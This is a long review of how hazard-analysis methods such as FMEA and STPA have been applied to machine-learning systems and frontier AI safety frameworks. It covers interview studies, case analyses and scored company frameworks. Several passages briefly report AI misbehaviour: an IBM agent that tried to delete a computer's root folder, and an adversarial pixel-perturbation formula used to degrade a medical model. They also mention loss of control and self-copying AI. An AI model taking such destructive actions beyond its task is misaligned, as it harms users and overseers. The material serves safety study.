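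The lowest scores were for longevity, meaning how well a benchmark keeps its value once developers know it. BBQ got 0 and GSM8K got 5, while AILuminate, which keeps its grading model secret, got 75. The engineers' criterion conflicts with one of the main arguments for benchmarks, that others can check and repeat the work. Academic researchers publish their questions for this reason, but doing so also lets developers train on them. McGregor and colleagues accept that a research benchmark may be right to stay public, but they object to using it to decide whether a product is safe.

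BenchRisk has inherited some weaknesses from the method it uses. Its severities and likelihoods are expert estimates, and multiplying them gives results that look more exact than they are, as with the risk priority number. When a benchmark has two safeguards against the same failure, the formula multiplies their effects, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. This is correct only if the safeguards work independently, the same assumption that caused trouble in the fault tree. Five reviewers who scored BBQ separately reached moderate agreement. People who helped create three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate and BBQ, also helped write BenchRisk. The real test would be whether users of a high-scoring benchmark make better decisions, and no one has yet shown that they do.

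McGregor and colleagues, like everyone else who counted papers or benchmarks, worked from public documents. Bean and colleagues note that their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports from major AI developers, but those reports contain only what the companies chose to publish. A company could carry out a full FMEA before launching a product and never mention it in a paper, just as a survey of aerodynamics journals would not turn up an aircraft maker's fault trees. To find out whether companies carry out such analyses, researchers have had to ask the people who build the systems.

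## What people who build ML systems say about hazard analysis

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who studied, assessed or managed the risks of ML systems. Eleven were researchers, nine advised or reviewed product teams, eight were managers, and two were engineers. The interviews took place between June and August 2022 and covered "social and ethical risks", meaning harm to users, society or the environment, such as discrimination.

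Most interviews lasted about an hour. After questions about current practice, the interviewer introduced FMEA using the example of a car tyre, and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes, and a ten-minute discussion followed. Participants talked through how they would apply the steps to an ML system they had assessed, but did not carry out an analysis.

### How companies looked for risks in 2022

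The participants had no shared definition of risk. Some used the word to mean harm to people, others a breach of their company's published AI principles, and a few a violation of human rights. One product manager had noticed that sociologists thought in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. Safety engineers also distinguish harm from failure. Many participants still saw some value in loose definitions, because a strict one might leave out the harms of a new technology.

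Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review team or programme. Assessments usually began with people looking for possible harms by reading about similar technologies, imagining worst cases or working through an internal list of questions. Engineers ran tests, which one engineer described as "bespoke for every project", and some managers questioned product teams about their methods. This process resembles the start of a hazard analysis, but teams had no common procedure to ensure that they looked in the same places. After launch, participants had no rigorous way to find harms that users, journalists or outside auditors had not reported.

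Some review was opt-in, so some teams skipped it. Companies judged product teams by their launches and research teams by their papers, and a review could delay either. The people who found a risk often had no authority to act on it, and what got fixed depended on the product team's priorities. Responsibility for a check could also be unclear. One product manager did not know whether the researchers who build a test dataset or the product managers who use it should check that it is representative.

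### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

Participants agreed strongly that FMEA and STPA would give their work a structure it lacked. A few found FMEA similar to exercises they already did. Participants liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what those people could lose, whereas FMEA did not prompt them to think about how people would use the system. But one ethicist warned that any map of commands and feedback would oversimplify social life, and others wondered how to draw one for ecological harm.

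STPA was also the less familiar of the two methods. One researcher said colleagues tend to look for a chain of causes and fix one link, so to use STPA they would first have to learn to see several relationships at once. A product manager called both methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants reasonably wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they tried it.

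Participants also had difficulty carrying out the steps. FMEA begins with a list of functions. They could list the functions of a product, such as an app that logs meals and informs its user, or the steps of making a model, from collecting data to deployment. They found it much harder to list the functions of the model itself, because a large model has no clear internal boundaries between them. They could name failure modes but doubted that they could find them all, and one researcher said nobody could tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. They also questioned how either method would work for a system with many uses or no defined use, such as a large language model.

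These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. Someone who finds STPA strange after five minutes might find it manageable after a course, or might like it less after a month of paperwork. It is also easy to praise "structure" in an interview. The interviews left too little time to properly discuss STPA's last step, which uncovered the out-of-date weight in the hospital example. The paper also reverses FMEA's detection score, giving the highest score to the failures a team is most likely to detect. This would move obvious failures up the list and hidden ones down. If the interviewer explained it the same way, participants were judging a slightly faulty version of FMEA.

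The sample has limits too. Rismani and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and four of the seven worked at Google. Most participants lived in North America and worked for large multinationals, and confidentiality limited what some could disclose. Ordinary product teams probably paid less attention to risk, because all the participants already dealt with it. Only two had engineering jobs, so the study's account of engineering culture comes mostly from engineers' colleagues.

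### A smaller study of hazard analysis

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic asked about hazard analysis directly in eight half-hour interviews, reported in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (March 2022). The participants included the safety lead of a large self-driving car company, a startup founder, several consultants and a professor who taught software engineering for AI.

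All eight participants considered it important to think about hazards, but only one described a formal process that their company tracked. That company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it, so the team used spreadsheets. Another participant had developed a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. The professor taught fault trees but saw no sign that students used them afterwards. One team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although designers often know most about how people will use a product.

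Participants said formal methods were mainly used in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, a company could have a reason not to look for hazards, because knowing about one might make it culpable for the harm. One participant had worked at a company that instead paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. As described, that scheme pays nothing for a warning that leads someone to prevent the failure.

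Fear of liability may also have affected the study. Martelaro and colleagues had personal connections to draw on, but they interviewed only eight of the 37 people they approached, and two of those eight asked to see the questions in advance. Companies with something to hide are probably underrepresented, though the other 29 people may have just been busy.

### What has changed since 2022

The work that Rismani's participants did has become more organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, a few committed individuals often improvised tests for unfair treatment. In studies from 2023 onwards, more participants described established tests, specialised jobs and internal databases of user-reported failures. Some companies had made good documentation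 part of employees' performance targets.

However, the old complaints persist. More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave this work low priority, and more than 120 reported that the people doing it lacked expertise or training. These figures cover the whole period and count papers, not companies, so they don't measure how common the problems are now. Most of the progress was in fairness tests, explanations of models' outputs, and documentation. A company could do all three well without asking what a nurse would do with a wrong dose. Most of the studies covered older kinds of ML, not generative AI.

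*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and comes closer to hazard analysis. The researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents, which are systems that use a model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. One agent had alarmed IBM's security team by trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds all its files.

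Each developer drew a *bow-tie diagram* of one risk, with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They then added the safeguards that should block each cause or limit each consequence. They did this within an interview of about an hour that also covered other tasks, so ordinary developers can use a simple structured method. But each chose a risk that their team had already tried to reduce, so the exercise shows that they could organise what they knew, but not whether they would have found new hazards.

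Lee and colleagues counted how many developers mentioned each obstacle. The last column below is a judgement based on their descriptions, not a finding of the study.

| Obstacle | Developers (of 35) | Could the company remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards add engineering work | 22 | Largely, with more staff and time |
| Safeguards are themselves inconsistent | 17 | Not with current technology |
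| The risk seems to be someone else's responsibility | 15 | Yes, by naming an owner |
| Mature safeguards do not exist yet | 13 | Not with current technology |
| Safeguards make the agent less useful | 12 | No, it can only choose a balance |
| Business priorities come first | 10 | Yes |
| There is no reliable way to assess the risk | 10 | Partly, by collecting realistic test cases |
| There is too little time | 9 | Yes |
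| There is little guidance or expertise | 9 | Partly, though few people have experience with agents |

The second row is a familiar problem. Many of the safeguards were themselves language models, like the checker on the hospital ward, and one developer said that adding one meant "introducing another point of failure". Other teams asked the user to approve risky actions, made actions reversible, or stopped the agent from passing confidential sales data to a web search. These simpler safeguards are more predictable, but some take away the freedom that makes an agent useful.

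The counts include only people who raised a point in conversation, so others may have agreed without mentioning it. All 35 worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board, and all had experience dealing with the risks of agents, so teams elsewhere may well be less prepared.

There is much less evidence about safety staff at the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that researchers still need to study. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This is evidence of serious concern, but it doesn't show how the companies look for hazards, because staff could be worried whether or not anyone has done a systematic analysis.

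When companies answer a survey for themselves, they give their official position, which may differ from what their engineers would say in a confidential interview. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a survey of this kind with 34 questions, nine of them about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Staff may not speak freely at work either. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. A hazard analysis might help them speak up, because the purpose of the meeting is to name what could go wrong, but it would fail if they stayed silent there too.

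### Which obstacles a company could remove

Incentives are the most consistently reported obstacle, and companies control them. A company can require review, let reviewers delay a launch, and name someone responsible for each hazard. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that regulation, or even the prospect of it, helped persuade their leaders to pay for such work. But a rule can also produce paperwork that changes nothing. One of Martelaro's consultants complained that some companies did hazard analyses mainly to placate newer employees.

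Companies that lack the skill can train people or hire safety engineers. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose a cheaper way, in which a language model carries out much of an STPA and developers check the results. When they tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails, the model listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, and these were merged into 50 under human supervision.

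That removes much of the work of making a list, but knowing what belongs on it still takes skill. One of the 50 hazards is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring its performance. In STPA's terms, this is a missing safeguard, not a hazard. The list is also five times as long as the method's handbook advises. A developer without training might not notice either problem.

The difficulties with the ML model itself are harder to remove, though they affect less of the analysis than the interviews might suggest. One of Rismani's researchers found it very hard to get people to write down a model of their entire system, but much of that can be done without understanding how the ML model works. A hospital can treat the language model as a single box and map who sees a suggested dose, who can stop it and who hears about mistakes. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot draw such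 a map alone, because it would need the hospital and every other customer to explain how they use its answers.

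## FMEA and STPA carried out on particular ML systems

Participants in the 2022 interviews wanted evidence that STPA worked before they tried it, and many doubted that anyone could list the functions of a large model. In the few published analyses of particular ML systems, some researchers dealt with this difficulty by testing the model first, and others by treating it as a black box and analysing the people and software around it.

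### A code-writing model at OpenAI

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained further on public code so that it could write programs from plain English instructions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) includes a hazard analysis of Codex that draws on Leveson's work. OpenAI published the analysis partly to encourage other large ML projects to do the same. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in more detail and applies it to a service that lets customers send requests to Codex and receive code.

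The team first evaluated what Codex could do. An engineer can look up how a pump behaves when its power supply drops, but the hazards and failure modes of ML models are often poorly understood, so the team had to test how Codex behaved as requests became harder. They graded requests by properties that software engineers use for formal specifications, such as how many variables a program must track and whether several processes run at once.

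Codex handled two or three related variables but did poorly with four or more. It never produced a correct program when processes running at the same time had to stay synchronised. Whether the code was right often depended on a single word in the request.

Results like these suggest where to look for hazards. For example, synchronisation faults may show up only once in many runs, so a beginner could easily deploy the code without noticing them. Khlaaf and colleagues assumed a skilled user when they measured Codex's capabilities, but they also considered inexperienced users in their hazard analysis. They rated hazards by probability and severity, and in some cases asked whether the harm would fall mainly on one group.

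A hazard analysis based on a model's abilities goes out of date when those abilities change. Current coding models can do much that Codex could not, so hazards that came from Codex's weaknesses may have shrunk, while other hazards come from greater competence. The Codex evaluation also needed an expert to interpret and classify the outputs, and a company would have to repeat that work for every new model.

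### Both methods on a text-to-image system

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system, which generates pictures from written prompts. They did not evaluate the model or use any details of how it works. They wanted to know whether the two methods would uncover social and ethical risks if analysts followed the standard steps without adapting them.

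The researchers, all from Google Research or McGill University, first held workshops with 15 artists who used such tools and interviewed eight people who had helped to develop, evaluate or release them. The lead author then applied both methods to three stages of a system's life. Each of the six analyses took about 10 to 12 hours, or less than two working weeks in total.

| Stage | What the analysis covered | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions |
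|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Six filtering steps that turn collected images and captions into training data | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | The image model, a filter for prompts and a filter for finished images | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A filmmaker who uses the tool to plan a video for a client | 11 | 9 |

The six data-processing steps came from the published documentation of Parti, a Google model. The first step removes records that contain sensitive data. A filter like this can do nothing, too little, too much, or something unintended, and the 22 failure modes are variations on these four possibilities. Twelve had clear social or ethical implications, and the other ten concerned image quality and how well the images matched the prompts.

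One row of the FMEA table is for a filter that misses some of the sensitive data. The effect is that the model might reproduce this data in its pictures, which has a severity of 9. The likely cause is a wrongly set threshold, with an occurrence score of 7. The existing safeguard is that developers watch the model's output for sensitive data. This gets a detection score of 5 (higher is worse). The row's risk priority number is therefore

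9 × 7 × 5 = 315

The same filter has two more scored rows:

| What the filter does | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses some sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Also removes harmless data, leaving too little to train on | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
| Removes nothing, because nobody required it to | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |

It makes sense that the leaky filter ranks first, because a leak shows up only after training has begun, whereas the team checks before training that someone has filtered the data and would probably notice if nobody had. But the most severe failure ranks last, below a dataset that is too small, so here too a team should read the severity column separately.

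The row also shows that its safeguard comes late, because developers see sensitive data in the pictures only after they have trained the model on it. Before training, they could instead test the filter on records they know to be sensitive. If that improved the detection score from 5 to 2, the risk priority number would fall from 315 to 126. This improvement is hypothetical, because the published analysis ended with the original scores.

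Another filter removes captions that are not in English. Both methods revealed that it may also remove English words that are new or that only certain groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained without those words may serve artists from those groups badly. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this failure in text-to-image systems. A benchmark could easily miss it, for example if the test captions had gone through the same filter.

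### An instruction that comes too late

The STPA of data processing started from what artists and developers said they valued. From this the researchers derived six losses: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They then named three hazards: the system creates training data that is low in quality, contains harmful content, or lacks diverse representation.

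The control structure has two teams and a set of automatic filters. A "responsible ML" team, which handles ethical and legal questions, tells the product team what the data must and must not contain. The product team designs the filters and sets their thresholds. In one of the 22 unsafe control actions, the responsible ML team provides its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters in time, which can lead to all three hazards.

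*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a later paper, returns to this case and gives the reasons for the delay. In one loss scenario, the responsible ML team has too many reviews to do at once, and the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. In another, the product team explains the product's purpose only late in the process, so the reviewers cannot adapt their requirements to it.

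These scenarios call for different remedies. An overloaded team needs more people or fewer reviews, while an uninformed one needs a deadline for the product team to describe the intended use. A company could also forbid filtering until the requirements arrive. Enforcing that rule would require someone with the power to delay a product, which reviewers in the 2022 interviews often lacked.

Only the STPA identified the problem of requirements being agreed too late, but the FMEA came close. The last row of the table above gives the cause of the failure as "no requirement to filter the data". The FMEA did not pursue this because its list of steps contained only filtering operations. If "agree on the requirements" had been one of the steps, "agree on them too late" would have been an obvious failure mode. The comparison therefore shows that STPA routinely leads analysts to examine people and their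 instructions, but it does not show that FMEA cannot do so.

The FMEA and STPA differed in similar ways at the other two stages. For integration, the FMEA included a prompt filter that fails on Arabic written in Latin letters. The STPA included missing feedback to the product team, which adjusts the image model without seeing what the output filter blocks and so may set the wrong limits for it. In the use stage, a client may give the filmmaker requirements too late, or the filmmaker may give up after a few disappointing prompts.

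The list for the use stage also includes prompts that "do not create very interesting images", because the analysis counts lost creativity as a loss. This puts dull images in the same kind of list as harmful misinformation. STPA provides no probabilities, so a team with such broad losses has to rank them by severity before it can decide what to fix.

### What the counts depend on

Each method produced 47 items across the three stages, but the equal totals mean little. The FMEA of data processing listed three to five failure modes for each step, so dividing the work into twice as many steps could have doubled the total. The researchers' FMEA of use also covered only three of the seven steps in the filmmaker's work, and their STPA of data processing covered only four of the six control actions.

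Rismani and colleagues describe the results as a proof of concept, not a complete analysis. Four of them had experience with the methods from training or industry, but none had ten years in safety engineering. Because the same person led both analyses, ideas from one could have carried over to the other.

The researchers checked their lists against research papers and media reports. Many of the items were known problems, such as filters that let sexual images through. This suggests that the methods identify real kinds of failure, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because researchers who know the literature may recall its examples even when they try to follow only the procedure. The items that nobody had reported are harder to judge because they could be discoveries or failures that never happen.

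Counts of this kind don't measure how many hazards the analysts missed. Finding that out would require comparing their hazards with a separate list, as the trials in a later section do.

### Drawing the boundary around the process

In the 2024 paper, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also turned STPA into a guideline for ML systems, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), based on three cases. The first is a linear model from a Dutch hospital that estimates whether a premature baby is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The second is a Canadian project to control insulin doses by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The third is the text-to-image case again, with the same 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, so it adds no new evidence.

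The four steps of STPA stayed the same, but the researchers had to interpret each one for ML.

| Step of STPA | What PHASE changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name losses and hazards | Losses include social harm and poor performance, and boundaries enclose processes | Loss of a baby's medical privacy, as well as loss of life |
| Draw the control structure | The same component can have different roles in different settings | A sepsis alarm that doctors may ignore in one hospital and must obey in another |
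| Find unsafe control actions | Very little, but whether an action is unsafe often depends on the organisation | Developers receive safety requirements too close to a deadline |
| Write loss scenarios | Analysts add cases in which the model's abilities or uses change | After retraining, a model no longer suits its old safeguards |

The most important change is where the analysts draw the system boundary, which in STPA should enclose what the designers can control. Developers can choose the training data, the type of model and the alarm threshold, but they cannot directly set what the model learns. Those who spoke to the researchers said they could see little of it either. A boundary around the model alone would therefore enclose the part they control least.

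The researchers drew three boundaries for the sepsis model, one around each stage of its life. They found 9 unsafe control actions in the preparation of the data, 12 in the development and testing of the model, and 12 in its use on the ward.

One of the data hazards shows why this helps. The training records may contain information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a certain blood test mainly when they are worried about a baby, a model could learn to predict sepsis from the order itself. It would score well on past records, since most of the babies with sepsis had the test, but it would tell doctors only what they already suspected, when the system is meant to warn them earlier. To find this hazard, an analyst has to ask how each piece of data got into the record.

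On the ward, the control structure depends on hospital policy. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback they can use to decide whether to test or treat. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is in effect a command, and the control structure gains another control action to examine. The software is identical in both cases, so an audit of its accuracy would give the same result, even though a false alarm is more dangerous where nobody may overrule it.

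Too many alarms are also unsafe, because doctors may stop paying attention to them and leave a baby untreated after a correct warning.

The insulin controller needed a different boundary because it sets doses without asking a person. The researchers drew one of its three boundaries around the device in operation. The hazards were too much insulin or too little. The 17 unsafe control actions concerned wrong amounts, wrong times and wrong glucose readings, and none related directly to a social or ethical risk. The loss scenarios included a broken pump and a glucose sensor that takes readings more or less often than the controller expects, both of which engineers could have found in a device without ML.

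The design of the controller raised problems more specific to ML. For instance, its developers must express the patient's health as a numerical reward, and a badly chosen reward could favour a quick fall in blood sugar over long-term health.

For the text-to-image tool, "use of the tool" was too vague a boundary, because people can use it for almost anything and nobody could say which hazards were controllable. The analysts narrowed it to one filmmaker making and publishing one kind of video, so the analysis doesn't cover a teacher or a political campaign that uses the same tool. The filmmaker controls the prompts and the decision to publish.

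PHASE departs less from STPA than it suggests. Leveson's definition of a loss already covers privacy leaks, and her account of accidents already includes gradual change. The guideline is mainly valuable for its worked examples, though these contain slips. For example, the analysis of the sepsis system lists "The physician misunderstands the output" as a hazard. Under the STPA handbook's rules, this is a possible cause rather than a hazard, and the analysis also uses the same misunderstanding to explain why doctors might act wrongly.

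None of the cases could show whether the method prevents harm. The sepsis model ran in the background without doctors acting on it, and the insulin controller was still a research project. PHASE also stops at the loss scenarios and leaves others to write the safety requirements. The researchers tried it with graduate students and revised it after their feedback, which helps make a guideline clear but does not test the hazards it identifies.

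### A simulated drone in the wind

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, moved the boundary of the analysis back to the model. They tested their method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning turns the drone's sensor readings directly into flight commands. Engineers can analyse route planning and obstacle avoidance separately in a conventional drone, but this network has no separate parts for those tasks.

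The researchers therefore trained the network on the whole mission and tested it in phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They reported results for obstacle avoidance, where one hazard was the drone coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They treated avoidance as a single command and went through the four kinds of unsafe control action: the drone might not avoid a tree, swerve when there is no tree, react too late, or react with the wrong strength.

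In ordinary STPA, the analysts would next reason about why each of these could happen. Senczyszyn and colleagues ran experiments instead, because nobody can interpret the network. They flew the drone past one tree 20 times at each of five wind speeds.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights. Judging by the flight paths, the main problem was how strongly it reacted. With three trees it did not turn sharply enough, and in medium wind it sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

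The flights in still air are the most instructive. The drone got past the single tree every time, a success rate of 100%, but it still came within 0.25 metres of the tree, so the hazard occurred without a loss. The researchers noticed this problem, which the success rate didn't show, because they had defined the hazard beforehand.

The effect of the wind is weaker evidence for STPA, because engineers would probably test a drone in wind anyway, and the study did not compare its method with ordinary testing.

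The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to use around obstacles like those in training and in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. Twenty flights are too few to support this conclusion. At 95% confidence, one failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, and even 20 successes would be compatible with a rate as high as 14%. The close passes in still air also count against the conclusion, because they broke one of the study's own safety constraints.

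To enforce a wind limit, a person or another system must also measure the wind and prevent a launch when it exceeds the limit. An ordinary STPA would include that decision in the control structure. This analysis used the phases of the mission instead of a control structure, so it does not include an operator, even though injury to a person is first on its list of losses.

The last stage of the method uses the findings to retrain the drone. The team planned extra training at each wind speed and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results for a later paper. It is therefore not yet known whether the retrained drone flies more safely, even in simulation.

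### An unreliable step in a medical workflow

In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), who work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital, borrowed a procedure that medical physicists use for radiation treatment. They didn't try to divide the model into parts. A team maps the whole workflow, carries out an FMEA, draws a fault tree, and then decides what checks to introduce. In their example, a scanner produces an image, an ML model marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment.

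They assumed that the model was unstable, meaning that a small change in the image could upset its output. A good test score does not rule this out. To demonstrate it, they trained a network to outline the liver in CT scans, which it did well, and then altered a scan by a standard formula:

altered scan = original scan + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The gradient shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the network's error, and the formula shifts every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in that direction. The altered scan looked almost the same to a person, but the network's outline was clearly worse. A hospital is unlikely to encounter scans that someone has deliberately altered like this, but such scans are still useful as a worst-case test.

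In the FMEA, the unstable model got an occurrence score of 3, a severity of 8 and a detection score of 10:

3 × 8 × 10 = 240

This was the highest number in the table. A hardware failure, which everyone would notice, got 5. Mercolli and colleagues warn that the scores are only illustrative and that such ratings are often subjective. The example shows that a hospital can include a model in an FMEA without knowing how it works, by giving it poor scores until there is reason to improve them.

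The fault tree appears to give a reason for lowering the model's detection score. A faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it, so the two events meet at an AND gate. Mercolli and colleagues say that a team could lower the score on this basis in the next round. Lowering it from 10 to 2, for example, would reduce the risk priority number from 240 to 48.

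Whether such a reduction is justified depends on how the physicians work, which the fault tree does not represent. A radiologist who reads the whole scan before looking at the model's marks has a fair chance of finding a tumour that the model missed, but one who saves time by looking only where the model has left a mark has almost no chance. The researchers advise against relying on this one barrier when the risk is high. They suggest that hospitals also test the model regularly on their own images, including corrupted ones, and after every software update.

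The imaging workflow was generic, but clinics have carried out FMEAs of real ones. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* describes an FMEA of an AI-driven form of radiotherapy in which staff adapt the treatment plan at each session. Three radiation oncologists, four physicists and two radiation therapists met seven times, for about an hour each time, with another physicist as moderator. The meetings took roughly 70 hours of staff time, not counting individual scoring, compared with 10 to 12 hours for each of the text-to-image analyses.

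The clinic did its first FMEA before it had experience with the treatment and repeated it after a year of use. The team dropped failure modes it now considered irrelevant and added others from recorded irregularities, its own experience and published studies. The original list was therefore incomplete, even though the people who wrote it knew the workflow well. The team could check the list against records of irregularities, which were not available for the analyses of the image tool, the sepsis alarm and the drone. Both versions would still omit any irregularity that nobody noticed.

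Fewer studies address whether the resulting changes make patients safer. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes an FMEA by Kisling and colleagues in which adding automated checks to the usual manual checks of computer-made treatment plans lowered both the average and the highest risk score. But these scores are estimates, and people who know that a new check exists will naturally rate errors as easier to catch. To find out whether the check works, a hospital would have to count the errors that reach patients with and without it, and serious errors are rare enough that this could take years.

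## What AI companies' published documents show about hazard analysis

Researchers have hardly studied the safety staff of the companies that build the most capable models, so the best public evidence of how those companies look for hazards is what they publish. The main documents are safety frameworks, in which a company states which risks it assesses and what safeguards it will apply. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, some AI companies promised to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve kept the promise and six did not.

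### How a safety framework works

A framework begins with a short list of risk areas. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four, usually from among cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. For each area, the company sets *capability thresholds*, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and tests its models against them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have matching safeguards, such as tighter security or filters on what the model will answer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compares also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are not good enough.

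OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees their decision.

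In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had rated an unreleased model, Astra, as a Critical cybersecurity risk, and that its framework committed it to pausing in that case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

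Thresholds work well for a danger that someone has already named. The company can spend weeks on difficult tests, and because it has committed itself in advance, outsiders can notice if it later changes the threshold. A hazard analysis has no fixed list of dangers, so it can also find causes unrelated to the model's capabilities. Suppose the loss is that AI agents damage a company's own software and nobody can undo it in time. The analysts might find causes that no test of the model would reveal, such as reviewers who have too many changes to read, a monitor set up for last year's model, or two managers who each believe the other can order a shutdown.

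Companies can also leave out hazards because of how they choose risk areas. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, which Stelling and colleagues summarise as plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Cohere leaves out the risk of AI systems that copy themselves, partly because the methods for researching such risks are immature. That is a fair reason not to set a threshold, since nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it, but a poor reason to leave the hazard off a list. STPA doesn't require hazards to be measurable, because a company can often prevent a hazard whose probability it cannot estimate.

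### Workshops, and what the newer documents add

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked for hazard analysis in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. He found that the companies mentioned workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method. He cites international risk management guidelines that call for such a method. Mylius also applied STPA to a published scenario about an AI agent working inside an AI company, and concluded that it can reveal causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss.

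A workshop is a reasonable way to find hazards. The radiotherapy clinic in the previous section carried out its FMEA in seven meetings, where staff went through the treatment step by step and scored each failure mode. A colleague could see from the resulting table which steps they had covered. Ten experts who spend a day discussing what worries them may find more serious hazards than the clinic did, but nobody can tell afterwards what they didn't consider.

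Newer documents go somewhat further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers to risk scenarios, threat models and "structured processes" for identifying catastrophic and systemic risks. This is closer to what Mylius wanted, though "structured processes" could cover anything from a full STPA to a well-run series of workshops. OpenAI wrote the document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of it dated from 2023.

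OpenAI's 2023 framework already provided for a search of this kind. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists "unknown risk identification" among the processes the framework established. Two years later, Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for a commitment to find new kinds of risk. OpenAI may have dropped the process from its framework or reduced it to a brief mention, and may still follow the process internally.

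### How reviewers score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three headings, another did it for governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

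The median score was 18% overall and 16% for identifying risks. No company committed to a process for discovering risks outside its chosen areas. None scored more than 10% for using testers' findings to update its account of how harm could occur. None published severity or probability scores for ranking its risks, which even a simple FMEA would contain. Meta scored highest for describing how a model could lead to harm, with 41%, because its framework sets out concrete scenarios and the abilities a model would need for each.

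The other main review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas, only one of which was safety frameworks. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), these three scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

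| Company | SaferAI: whole framework | SaferAI: identifying risks | Place in the index (of nine) |
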